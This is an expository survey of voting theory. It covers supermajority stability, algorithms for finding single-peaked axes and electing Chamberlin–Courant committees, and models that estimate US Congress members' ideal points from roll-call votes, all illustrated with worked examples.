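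The bound is the best possible. If two-thirds of the votes are enough to replace a proposal, an electorate with a third of its voters at each corner of a triangle can keep replacing any proposal. Real electorates are rarely divided this way. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which the average voter's favourite is unbeatable if a change requires 64 per cent of the votes, however many dimensions there are.

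To see where the figure comes from, suppose that voters have Euclidean preferences and their ideal points are spread evenly over a region without dents. Anyone who prefers y to the average point is on y's side of a straight cut, with the average on the other side. By a theorem from geometry, such a cut leaves at most this share of the region on y's side:

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

The formula gives 50 per cent in one dimension, 55.6 in two and 57.8 in three. The required majority rises towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2 per cent, as the number of dimensions grows. The same upper limit applies when the density of voters is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, as for a bell curve. This condition allows a lopsided electorate but excludes one divided into well-separated camps.

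A supermajority rule can keep an outcome in place after most voters have turned against it. But the threshold often needs to be only slightly above a majority for an unbeaten point to exist. In both of Miller's examples with 435 voters, one with the voters evenly scattered and the other with them split into two camps, an unbeaten point exists if a change requires 230 votes instead of 218.

### Committees in the laboratory

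Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested these predictions by asking groups of five people to choose a point on a blackboard. Each person had an assigned ideal point and earned more money the closer the group's final choice was to it. Anyone the experimenter recognized could propose a new point, and the group voted on each proposal. The session ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

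In some groups, the members' ideal points allowed an unbeaten point, and the members chose that point or one near it. The unbeaten point predicted the results better than rival theories from economics, sociology and game theory did. Other groups had no such point, but their choices were much less scattered than the instability theorems might suggest. Results with high payments differed considerably from those with low payments, which led Fiorina and Plott to doubt whether we can learn much about politics from experiments with little at stake.

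Later experiments make the unbeaten point look less important. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) found that whether one exists does not by itself determine what a committee does when its members can talk freely. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees with two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements of ideal points made a series of decisions instead of one. Their choices moved away from the unbeaten point as the experiment went on, and whether one existed again made no noticeable difference. So small groups usually make fairly predictable choices, but the theory of unbeaten points does not fully explain them.

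### Riker's pessimism

The political scientist William Riker argued from the instability theorems that winners in politics are never secure, because the losers can always look for a new issue or proposal that will split the winning majority. In his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*, he added that we cannot learn what the people want from the result of a vote, so the point of elections is to let voters remove officials.

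Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, replied that a model without an unbeaten point does not mean that anything can happen. Equally, having such a point guarantees little. They give an example in which a change needs three votes out of four:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | a | b | c | d |
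| Second | b | c | d | a |
| Third | e | e | e | e |
| Fourth | c | d | a | b |
| Worst | d | a | b | c |

Alternative e ties with each of the others by two votes to two, so it is unbeaten but never replaces any of them. A group that starts elsewhere therefore never reaches e. It can instead cycle among the other four, since a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a.

Gerry Mackie later disputed Riker's claim that cycles are common. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie overstated the case but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Riker's. In Ingham's view, the paradoxes are more troubling for theories that give citizens a limited role, as Riker's does, than for those in which citizens decide policies themselves. The theorems cannot show how often real electorates cycle.

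The theorems justify part of Riker's warning, that a majority decision on several issues may depend a good deal on how someone framed the question. But he seems to overstate the broader instability for large electorates without separate camps, where most proposals that could win are close to the centre.

### Single-peakedness in several dimensions

We could try to restore a consistent majority ranking by requiring preferences to be single-peaked in several dimensions. Elkind and colleagues discuss a definition that uses d left-to-right orders of the alternatives instead of one. An alternative b is between a and c only if it lies between them in every order. A profile is single-peaked in d dimensions if we can choose the orders so that no voter ranks an alternative below both of two others that it lies between.

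Adding orders makes this easier to satisfy, because fewer alternatives are between others in all of them. With four alternatives, two orders are enough to remove the restriction altogether:

- a, b, c, d
- b, a, d, c

Of a, b and c, the middle alternative is b in the first order but a in the second. The other three sets of three also have different middles in the two orders. No alternative is therefore between two others in both orders, so voters may hold any of the 24 rankings, including those in Condorcet's cycle.

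Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with at most 2^(2^(d−1)) alternatives satisfies the definition in d dimensions. The limit is 2 alternatives in one dimension, 4 in two, 16 in three and 256 in four. With one more alternative, at least one profile fails. Using a slightly weaker definition, Xin Sui and colleagues studied real elections and found pairs of orders that fitted 47 to 65 per cent of voters. Elkind and colleagues suggest that such figures may be this high partly because the condition is easy to satisfy.

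Euclidean preferences have a similar weakness if we are free to choose the positions. Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier showed that we can represent the preferences of any n voters by distances in n dimensions. Each voter gets a separate axis, along which we place the alternatives in that voter's order of preference. The voter's ideal point is so far out along this axis that the other axes hardly affect the distances. A spatial model of preferences is therefore informative only if it has few dimensions compared with the number of voters and alternatives, or if we know the positions beforehand, as we do with budgets.

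## Electing a committee from ranked ballots: algorithms that find and use a hidden order

Seven members of a society must elect two representatives from five candidates. They hand in these ballots:

| Ballot | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | B, E, D, A, C |
| 2 | A, E, C, B, D |
| 3 | D, B, E, A, C |
| 4 | E, B, A, D, C |
| 5 | A, C, E, B, D |
| 6 | B, D, E, A, C |
| 7 | E, A, C, B, D |

In this kind of committee election, the ballots are the only evidence of a left-to-right order among the candidates, whereas the order of tax rates is known before anyone votes. Five candidates have 60 possible orders, counting mirror images once, so a computer could try them all. Twenty candidates have more than 10^18, so we need a better method.

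### Finding the axis

C is last on ballots 1, 3, 4 and 6, and D is last on ballots 2, 5 and 7. Only the candidates at the ends of an axis can come last, so C and D must be at the ends.

The next step removes C and D. Among the remaining three candidates, A comes last on ballots 1, 3, 4 and 6, and B on ballots 2, 5 and 7, so A and B take the outer two of the free places, with E between them. Ballot 1 ranks B first, and D above A above C. If A stood next to D, it would lie between B and D, and ballot 1 ranks it below both. That would be a valley, so A must stand next to C. By the same reasoning, ballot 5 requires B to stand next to D. The axis is C, A, E, B, D, and all seven ballots are single-peaked on it.

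Sometimes a candidate can go in either of two places on the axis because the ballots don't determine which. Elkind and colleagues explain that this happens only when all voters rank the same set of candidates at the top, in whatever order. Reversing the part of the axis that contains those candidates leaves it valid, and any two valid axes differ only by such reversals. Their example has nine candidates and 16 valid axes.

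With n voters and m candidates, the method takes time proportional to mn, the number of entries on the ballots, so it is about as fast as reading the ballots.

Once we know the axis, we can also learn a new voter's ranking with fewer questions. We ask which of the two end candidates the voter likes less, put that one last, and repeat with the candidates that remain. This takes m−1 questions for m candidates, so 19 for 20 candidates. Without an axis, any method that compares two candidates at a time needs at least 62 questions for some rankings of 20 candidates.

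### Consecutive ones

John Bartholdi and Michael Trick gave the first fast method for finding an axis in 1986, by turning the ballots into a table of zeros and ones. Each column stands for a candidate, and each row marks the top few candidates on one ballot. These are the rows for ballot 4, with the columns in two different orders:

| Top candidates | Columns A, B, C, D, E | Columns C, A, E, B, D |
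| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| E, B | 0 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| E, B, A | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| E, B, A, D | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 |

A ranking is single-peaked exactly when each of its top sets is consecutive on the axis. So finding an axis means reordering the table's columns until the 1s in each row are adjacent, which is known as the *consecutive-ones problem*. In 1976, Kellogg Booth and George Lueker showed how to solve it in time proportional to the size of the table, using a method that returns every valid order.

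The table has m columns and about mn rows, so this takes longer than working inwards from the ends. But it also works when voters approve candidates instead of ranking them, since each ballot is then a single row. For such ballots, *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025) shows that a computer can find an axis using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

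The same approach finds a circular order of the candidates if the ones may run off one end of the table and continue at the other. For trees, Trick published a method in 1989 that again starts with the last-ranked candidates. Each of them must be at the end of a branch, joined to one neighbour. Voters who rank the end candidate first must rank that neighbour second, and all other voters must rank the neighbour above the end candidate.

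### Lining up the voters

The seven ballots are also single-crossing, though not in the order in which they arrived. To find the right order, we count the pairs of candidates on which two ballots disagree. If one voter stands between two others on a single-crossing line, these counts add up like distances along a road. Ballots 1 and 2 disagree on six of the ten pairs, so we can put ballot 1 at position 0 and ballot 2 at position 6 and place the others by comparing them with both:

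| Ballot | Disagreements with ballot 1 | Disagreements with ballot 2 | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | −1 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The only possible order is therefore 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. Neighbouring ballots in this order disagree on 1, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1 pairs of candidates. The total is nine, the number of pairs on which ballots 3 and 5 disagree, so no pair switches twice, which confirms the order. Ballot 4 is in the middle, and the majority ranking matches it: E, B, A, D, C.

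Elkind and colleagues show that, with n voters and m candidates, this takes time proportional to nm log m, slightly longer than finding an axis. As of 2022, they did not know whether it could be done as fast as reading the ballots.

### Patterns that rule out an order

When no order exists, a few ballots are often enough to prove it:

| Structure | Ballots that rule it out |
| --- | --- |
| Single-peaked | Three voters who each put a different one of three candidates last of the three; or two voters, one ranking b below a and d but above c, the other ranking b below c and d but above a |
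| Single-crossing | Three voters, each of whom disagrees with both others on some pair; or four voters with all four combinations of opinions on two pairs |
| Value-restricted | Three voters with the rankings in Condorcet's cycle |

A profile that contains none of the patterns listed for a structure has that structure. Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved this for single-peaked preferences in 2011, and Robert Bredereck and colleagues proved it for single-crossing ones in 2013.

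The three-voter pattern rules out a single-crossing order because one of the three voters must stand between the other two. If that voter alone prefers x to y, opinion on x and y switches twice, and single-crossing allows only one switch. The four-voter pattern is the one we saw in the town committee.

Peters and Lackner found a similar list for circles. For example, no circle fits three voters whose top two candidates are a and b, a and c, and a and d, because each pair would have to be adjacent and a can have only two neighbours.

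Two, three or four unusual voters can produce any of these patterns, so large electorates seldom fit a structure exactly. Researchers have used survey data from national elections to study how many voters do fit.

### Recognizing Euclidean preferences

We may also be able to infer something about distances from the ballots. Suppose the candidates and voters have positions on a line and each voter ranks the candidates by closeness. Ballot 7 ranks E above A and C above B, so its voter is to the right of the midpoint between A and E and to the left of the midpoint between C and B. This is possible only if E and B are further apart than C and A. Similarly, ballot 4 ranks D above C and E above B, which requires B and D to be closer together than C and E. Positions of 0 for C, 1 for A, 2 for E, 4 for B and 5 for D meet both requirements, and they fit all seven ballots if we place the voters suitably.

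If a voter prefers one candidate to another, the voter is on the preferred candidate's side of the midpoint between them, which gives a linear inequality. Once the order of the candidates is fixed, a computer can quickly solve all the inequalities or show that they conflict. The choice of order matters because a profile can be single-peaked on several axes, not all of which allow Euclidean positions. For example, the rankings b, c, a, d and c, b, d, a are both single-peaked on the axes a, b, c, d and d, b, c, a, but only the first allows Euclidean positions. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne solved this problem in 1994 with a method that uses the single-crossing order of the voters to choose an axis. If no positions fit that axis, none fit any other.

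No finite list of forbidden patterns characterizes Euclidean preferences, even on a line. Jiehua Chen and colleagues proved this in 2017 by constructing sets of n ballots that impose a cycle of inequalities. The first ballot requires one gap between candidates to be smaller than a second gap, the next requires the second to be smaller than a third, and so on until the last requires the final gap to be smaller than the first. No placement of voters and candidates on a line fits all n ballots, but removing any one ballot makes the rest consistent. Since n can be as large as we like, every finite list misses some of these sets.

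In two or more dimensions, recognition is far harder. Dominik Peters showed in 2017 that it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Even when suitable positions exist, writing their coordinates as whole numbers can take exponentially many digits.

### The Chamberlin–Courant rule

The society could elect E and B, the top two in the majority ranking. But voter 5, who prefers A and C, would have only a third choice on the committee, while voter 4 would have both a first and a second choice. In 1983, John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed a rule designed instead to give each voter one representative they like.

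Each voter's representative is their favourite member of the committee. With five candidates, a committee gets four points from a voter whose representative is their first choice, three for a second choice, and so on down to none for a last choice. The committee with the most points wins. Here A and B win with 25 points, ahead of E and B with 24, so the candidate who beats all the others one-to-one is not elected. That seems reasonable if the aim is to give everyone a spokesperson, but less so if the committee must decide by majority vote, since both members may be some way from the median voter.

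Finding the best committee is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Suppose that voters are satisfied only if at least one of their top two candidates wins. If each candidate is a street junction and each voter is a street joining their top two, then a committee of k members satisfies everyone when its k junctions touch every street. Deciding whether such a set of junctions exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

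Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) point out in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* that if voters may approve of any number of candidates and the aim is to satisfy as many voters as possible, it is NP-hard even to guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the maximum.

### Building the committee from left to right

When preferences are single-peaked on an axis, we can build the committee by adding members from left to right. Suppose that p is the rightmost member so far and we add t, further to the right. A voter whose representative is q, to the left of p, prefers q to p. They can't also prefer t to p, because their preference would then fall from q to p and rise again from p to t. They therefore prefer q to t and keep q as their representative. Only voters whose representative is p can switch to t, so the gain from adding t depends on p and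 not on the other members.

For the society, these are the points each candidate would get as the only member, and the gains from adding another to the right:

| Rightmost member | Points alone | Add A | Add E | Add B | Add D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 7 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| A | 16 | | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| E | 20 | | | 4 | 3 |
| B | 17 | | | | 1 |

The best pair with E on the right is A and E, with 16 + 7 = 23 points. With B on the right, the best pair is A and B, with 16 + 9 = 25, and with D on the right, it is E and D, with 20 + 3 = 23. A and B win because they have the highest total.

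With two seats, this method still compares all ten possible pairs, so it saves work only from the third seat on. To find the best committee of three that ends with B, we take the best pair ending with each candidate to B's left, add the gain from B, and keep the highest total, without going back to the ballots. A and E have 23 points and B adds 4, for a total of 27, the highest for any three. For ten seats and 50 candidates, there are more than ten billion possible committees but only 1,225 gains to calculate.

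Nadja Betzler and colleagues published this method, an example of *dynamic programming*, in 2013. It takes time proportional to m²n. Sornat and colleagues reduced this to little more than the time needed to read the ballots by treating the election as a search for the path of least total weight that follows the axis in a fixed number of steps.

They also considered elections in which a few candidates do not fit on the axis, such as new politicians whom voters cannot yet place on the left or right. With d such candidates, we can try each subset of them as committee members and fill the remaining seats from the candidates on the axis. This multiplies the work by 2^d, or 1,024 for ten such candidates. Sornat and colleagues argued that no method could improve on this factor in general, assuming a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain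 logic problems. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), reported that OpenAI's AI had refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof. This also refutes the strong form, so a faster method may exist. The Chamberlin–Courant rule is still NP-hard, since that result depends on neither conjecture.

The method is even simpler if the aim is to do as well as possible by the worst-off voter. Suppose we want to elect at least one of each voter's top two candidates. Each voter's top two are neighbours on the axis. We move along it from left to right and elect a candidate only when some voter without a representative would otherwise miss out. Voter 5's top two are C and A, so we elect A, which also satisfies voters 2 and 7. The next voters to run out of options are 1 and 4, whose top two are E and B, so we elect B, which satisfies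 all the remaining voters.

Single-crossing preferences make the rule easy to compute for another reason. Each committee member represents a consecutive block of voters in the single-crossing order. In the order 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, for example, B represents the first four voters and A the last three. An algorithm can therefore search for the best way to divide the order into blocks.

### Other rules on lines, trees and circles

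Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees most with the voters. Finding that ranking is NP-hard in general, but if the majority relation is transitive and has no ties, then the majority relation is the Kemeny ranking, because it orders every pair the way most voters do. For the society, the Kemeny ranking is E, B, A, D, C.

Winners under Young's rule and the rule of Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) are also easy to compute when preferences are single-peaked. Both rules score each candidate by the fewest changes that would make that candidate a Condorcet winner. Young's rule counts voters removed, while Dodgson's rule counts swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots. An existing Condorcet winner scores zero under both. With an even number of voters, Dodgson's rule needs a separate method, which Felix Brandt and colleagues found.

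The best committee under *proportional approval voting* is easy to find on a line for a different reason. A voter gives a committee one point for the first member they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Finding the best committee is hard in general because each candidate must be either in or out. Allowing fractions of candidates turns the problem into a linear programme, which computers solve quickly, but the solution may include half a candidate. If every voter approves of an unbroken stretch of the axis, some best solution always contains only whole candidates.

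Burt Monroe's variant of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which requires each member to represent about the same number of voters, remains NP-hard even for single-crossing preferences. For single-peaked preferences and the points used above, its computational complexity was still unknown in 2022.

Trees and circles make different rules easy:

| What we want to find | Line | Tree | Circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
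| Young's winner | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Kemeny's ranking | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Chamberlin–Courant committee | Easy | NP-hard | Easy |

Kemeny's rule remains hard to compute when ballots are single-peaked on a tree. Adding a candidate whom everyone ranks first makes any set of ballots single-peaked on a star with that candidate at the hub, but ranking the other candidates is as hard as before. The Chamberlin–Courant rule is easy to compute on a tree with few leaves or few internal nodes.

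A winning committee is easier to find when preferences are single-peaked on a circle than when they are single-peaked on a tree, even though only the tree guarantees a Condorcet winner. So structures that make majorities consistent do not necessarily make computation easy. Elkind and colleagues make a similar point about value restriction, which is enough for a transitive majority relation but provides too little information about the ballots to help with electing committees.

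### Easier manipulation

Some computer scientists have suggested that NP-hardness could protect elections from manipulation by making it too hard for voters to work out how to exploit the rule. This protection can disappear when voters' preferences are single-peaked along an axis.

Suppose each shareholder votes against one of three candidates, using all their shares, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. Candidate c already has 10 votes against, and a and b have none. A group of shareholders with 20 votes in total wants c to at least tie for first. They must cast exactly 10 votes against a and 10 against b, so they have to split their holdings into two groups with equal totals. With many holdings of different sizes, finding such a split is NP-hard.

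If every ballot must be single-peaked, only the candidates at the two ends can be ranked last, so nobody votes against the middle one. A candidate at one end can then win or tie only if nobody votes against them, and their supporters can vote against the candidate at the other end without having to calculate anything.

With m candidates, up to m−3 voters who do not fit the axis make no difference, because at least one of the m−2 candidates not at the ends still has no votes against. With one more such voter, the problem is again NP-hard.

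It remains NP-hard for a group to manipulate the Borda count when preferences are single-peaked and voters have different weights, and Toby Walsh showed in 2007 that the same is true of the single transferable vote. These results offer limited protection, because NP-hardness means only that some elections are hard to manipulate, and typical ones may be easy.

### Ordering French candidates and US justices

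French pollsters usually list presidential candidates from left to right, but they don't agree on the order. Delemazure, Dong and colleagues studied how to derive one from surveys in which people say which candidates they approve of (*Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots*, 2024). In a perfect order, the candidates each person approves of would all be next to each other. Real data rarely allow this, so researchers have to decide which departures matter most.

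They compared five methods, each of which gives every ballot a cost and looks for the axis with the lowest total. Here are the costs of two ballots on the axis a, b, c, d, e:

| Method | What it counts | Approves a, b, d, e | Approves a, e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter deletion | Ballots with a gap | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum flips | Approvals to add or remove to close the gaps | 1 | 1 |
| Ballot completion | Approvals to add to close the gaps | 1 | 3 |
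| Minimum swaps | Swaps of neighbours on the axis to close the gaps | 2 | 3 |
| Forbidden triples | Unapproved candidates, each counted once for every approved pair around them | 4 | 3 |

Ballot completion suits voters who leave out a candidate they have never heard of, which seems a more likely mistake than approving of someone by accident. Researchers have applied it to data from the French elections of 2012 and 2017, and the resulting axes were close to the orders the media discussed.

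Delemazure and colleagues found a theoretical argument for voter deletion. It is the only method that adds up a penalty for each ballot and meets two conditions. First, if some voters change their ballots to fit the chosen axis better, the axis stays the same. Second, if several candidates have identical support, removing one of them does not change the order of the others. But no method of this kind can meet the second condition and always place candidates with identical support next to each other. They found no reason to recommend minimum flips.

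They also used the methods to order US Supreme Court justices from conservative to progressive, based on the justices' votes. Their experiments suggest that approvals may produce better axes than rankings. All five methods give only an order, whereas the statistical methods that political scientists use for Congress also estimate distances.

Checking whether any axis fits every voter is quick, but finding the axis that fits the most voters is NP-hard. For a French presidential election, a computer can still find it by trying every axis. The 11 candidates in 2017 give about 20 million axes.

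### Proportional committees by lottery

Two seats cannot be divided in exact proportion between groups that make up, say, 60 and 40 per cent of the voters. A lottery that gives each candidate a suitable chance of election can make the division proportional on average, but an unlucky draw might still leave a large group without a representative. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* shows how an axis helps to prevent this.

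Suppose that the society wants its candidates, in the order C, A, E, B, D, to have chances of 20, 60, 40, 50 and 30 per cent. We lay these end to end on a strip of length 2, pick a random point in the first half, and elect the candidate at that point and the one exactly 1 further along:

| Random point | Elected | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | C and E | 20% |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | A and B | 50% |
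| 0.7 to 0.8 | A and D | 10% |
| 0.8 to 1 | E and D | 20% |

Every candidate has the intended chance of election, and any stretch of the axis whose candidates' chances add up to at least 100 per cent always gets a seat. For example, the chances of E, B and D add up to 120 per cent, so every possible committee includes at least one of them. This method, *systematic rounding*, comes from statistics, where William Madow described it in 1949. It is the only lottery with the given chances in which every stretch of the axis gets its expected number of seats, rounded up or down.

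A committee is *core stable* if no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to elect candidates whom every member would prefer. If each voter approves of an unbroken stretch of the axis and the candidates' chances of election are core stable, then every committee that systematic rounding can produce is also core stable. Systematic rounding gives each voter at least their expected number of approved candidates, rounded down. If a group could do better than the elected committee, each member would get at least one more approved candidate, and therefore more than their expected number. The group could then also have objected to the chances, which contradicts the assumption that they were core stable.

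Voters may like some candidates more than others, instead of just approving or disapproving of each. In that case, even if preferences are single-peaked, no lottery rule can always offer core-stable chances and also ensure that every committee it draws gives large groups with a shared favourite some minimum representation. A rule can always do both if a group may object to the chances only when it could at least double every member's expected satisfaction. This is impossible with any threshold below two.

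## Votes in the US Congress: estimating positions and counting dimensions

Tie four knots in a string, one for each of the parties A, B, C and D, at 0, 2, 5 and 9 centimetres from one end. Now pick the string up at the 4-centimetre mark and let both halves hang down. From top to bottom, the knots come in the order C, B, A, D, which is how a voter at 4 would rank the parties by distance. Holding the string elsewhere gives other rankings:

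| Voter's position | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 to 2.5 | B, A, C, D |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | B, C, A, D |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | C, B, A, D |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | C, B, D, A |
| 5.5 to 7 | C, D, B, A |
| Above 7 | D, C, B, A |

An analyst starts with the rankings and wants to recover the string. The American psychologist Clyde Coombs worked out how to do this in 1950 and called it *unfolding*. The two opposite rankings give the order of the parties. The analyst then arranges the other five rankings between these two so that neighbours differ by one swap, which gives the order of the midpoints at which voters switch.

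As with the society's ballots, the rankings contain some information about distances. For example, the ranking C, B, A, D is possible only if A and B are closer together than C and D are.

Members of Congress vote yea or nay on one proposal at a time instead of submitting rankings, so estimating their positions requires a different method.

### From yeas and nays to positions

The standard model, which Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers set out in 2004, treats each vote as a choice between two points on a line. A yea leads to y, and a nay leads to n, usually the status quo. For a member whose ideal point is x, a yea is worth −(x − y)² and a nay is worth −(x − n)², each plus a random amount for everything the model leaves out. Without the random amounts, the yea is better by

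2(y − n) × (x − c), where c = (y + n)/2.

So the member leans towards whichever outcome is nearer, and c, the midpoint, is the *cutting point* between likely supporters and likely opponents. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, go through the remaining steps. If the difference between the random amounts follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the probability of a yea is

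Φ(β(x − c)), where β = 2(y − n)/s

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose that a bill would move policy from 0 to 0.8 and that s is 0.4. Then c is 0.4 and β is 4. A member at 0.4 votes yea with a probability of 50 per cent, one at 0.65 with 84 per cent and one at 0.9 with 98 per cent. But a bill that moves policy only from 0.3 to 0.5 gives the same probabilities if s is 0.1, so we can infer from the votes where the members divided but not where the alternatives were.

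Nobody observes x, c or β, so researchers look for the values that make the actual votes most probable. If one member voted yea on this bill and another voted nay, placing them at 0.65 and 0.15 gives the two votes a joint probability of 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.71. Swapping their positions lowers it to about 0.03. For the whole chamber, a computer can adjust the members' positions with the bills held fixed, then adjust the bills with the members held fixed, and keep alternating until the values settle.

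Unexpected votes help in estimating the distances between members. If everybody always voted for the nearer outcome, the votes would reveal the members' order but little about how far apart they are. Members close to a cutting point vote for the more distant outcome more often than members far from it, so the frequency of these votes is a guide to distance.

### How many dimensions Congress needs

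The best-known estimates come from NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It uses every recorded vote since 1789 except those in which the minority was smaller than 2.5 per cent, because a nearly unanimous vote does little to distinguish members' positions (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016, *NOMINATE and American Political Development*).

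NOMINATE replaces the squared distance with a bell curve, so members far from both outcomes hardly care which one wins. If we measure distance in standard deviations of the curve, a member at the yea outcome and 1 from the nay outcome gains 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 from a yea. A member 4 from the yea outcome and 5 from the nay outcome gains less than 0.001. With squared distances, the second member would gain nine times as much as the first.

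Researchers often judge such models by the share of individual votes they classify correctly. This share needs a baseline, because anyone can classify 90 per cent of the votes in a 90–10 division by guessing that everyone joined the winning side. Poole and Rosenthal's historical results are roughly these:

| Method | Votes classified correctly, per cent |
| --- | --- |
| Always guess the majority side | 67 |
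| One dimension | 83 |
| Two dimensions | 85 |

One dimension removes about half of the baseline's errors, and a second removes only a few more. The first dimension has mostly separated liberals from conservatives. According to Voteview's *About the project*, the second reflects divisions within the parties, which at different times have concerned slavery, currency, nativism and civil rights.

The second dimension has since faded. Voteview's *Current Versus Past DW-NOMINATE Scores* (2015) describes the Congresses just before 2015 as nearly one-dimensional, with at least 90 per cent of votes classified correctly.

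For the House of 2023–24, how much a second dimension matters depends on the model. In *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) fitted two-dimensional models to 1,225 votes by 451 members. In the standard model, the members' positions had a standard deviation of 0.75 on the first dimension and 0.18 on the second. They then tried a model in which bills also have positions, and members are less likely to vote yea on bills further from their own position. The standard deviation on the second dimension rose to 0.69, and the far-right Freedom Caucus separated from other Republicans.

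The two models predicted the votes about equally well, so the votes are not enough to determine which model is right. In simulations with six factions, the standard model merged them into about three groups, while the distance model kept them separate. This is a reason not to treat a small second dimension as proof that the parties are united.

### Party discipline and the agenda

Suppose that the majority party in the House has three equal wings whose rankings of three health bills form Condorcet's cycle. Every wing prefers any of the bills to current law, while the other party dislikes all three equally. The leaders choose one bill, and it passes on a party-line vote. If they handle every issue this way, one dimension will classify every vote correctly. Yet a majority of the members who have a preference among the three bills would replace whichever one passed with another. The voting record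 doesn't show this cycle because the House never votes between the bills.

A party label would classify those votes just as well as a position on a line. So when members nearly always vote with their party, a 90 per cent success rate is weak evidence about their preferences. A fairer test would measure how well the model predicts which members break with their party.

Leaders can also pressure members. Minozzi and Volden (2013), in *Who Heeds the Call of the Party in Congress?*, tried to separate this pressure from members' preferences in House votes between 1973 and 2006. They identified votes that the parties seemed to have influenced and used the rest to estimate "party-free" ideal points. Extreme members responded to their party's calls more than moderates did.

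The comparison is difficult because a member's estimated position already depends on party loyalty. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) points out that members who often vote against their party usually vote with the other party, so the standard model places them closer to it. Some of the link between extremity and loyalty may therefore result from how researchers calculate the positions.

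In *Ideology and Strategic Party Disloyalty in the US House of Representatives*, Kirkland and Slapin examined 35 years of votes and found that when a party gained the majority, its extreme members became less loyal and its moderates more loyal. Members' preferences presumably did not change overnight, so the shift may be strategic, but the agenda also changed, which could explain it too.

### When both ends vote no

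In early 2019, the House voted on a bill to prevent a partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it did not fund a border wall, and some of the most liberal Democrats opposed it because it did not cut funding for border detention enough. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, use this vote to show that the standard model, which has only one cutting point, cannot place a bill's supporters between two groups of opponents. As a result, it tends to estimate similar positions for members who vote alike.

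This is why NOMINATE placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the progressive Democrats known as the Squad, to the right of 69 per cent of House Democrats in 2019–20, making her look like a moderate.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery instead fitted a model in which support can peak at some point on the line and fall on either side. It moved Ocasio-Cortez and three of her allies to the liberal end and described the votes better overall. Nearly 17 per cent of that House's votes did not follow the usual pattern, in which support only rises or only falls from left to right. In simulations where the data did follow that pattern, the new model gave almost the same positions as the standard one.

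However, members with the same views can differ in how often they protest. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) examines one resolution that all the Republicans and only three Democrats opposed, so a curve that predicts opposition from everyone at the left end would be wrong about most of the members there.

Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, therefore give each majority-party member a separate probability r of casting a protest vote. It applies only when at least 90 per cent of the party votes yea. If p is the usual probability of a yea, the probability of a nay becomes

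r + (1 − r)(1 − p).

Suppose that in the standard model a very liberal member votes yea with probability p = 0.9999. The probability of a nay is then one in 10,000, and the computer can raise it only by moving the member's estimated position towards the centre. If r is 0.05, the probability of a nay is already about 5 per cent, so the estimate can stay at the position that fits the member's other votes.

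In the House of 2021–22, the standard model ranked the six members of the Squad between 56th and 187th most liberal, while the adjusted model put all six among the seven most liberal. Protest votes made up fewer than one in 500 of all votes from 1889 to 2022, so a few unusual votes can badly distort a member's position. Adding dimensions to the standard model did not produce the same correction. Fowler and Lewis also checked the majority party's positions against estimates from campaign donations, and the adjusted positions matched these better in 20 of the 21 Congresses with data.

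Another solution is to place members on a circle instead of a line, so that the two extremes can be neighbours. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) describes work by Xingchen Yu and Abel Rodríguez that takes this approach. Their circular model explained House votes from 1988 to 2019 better than the usual straight-line models.

That does not mean the members' preferences are single-peaked on a circle. Suppose policy is at 5, a bill would move it to 3, and a member wants 0. If the member's preferences are single-peaked on the line, the member prefers the bill to the status quo, but may still vote nay to protest or in the hope of getting a bill at 1 later. Some members, though, might really prefer the status quo to a half-measure, which would put a valley at 3 in their preferences. The recorded vote is nay in every case.

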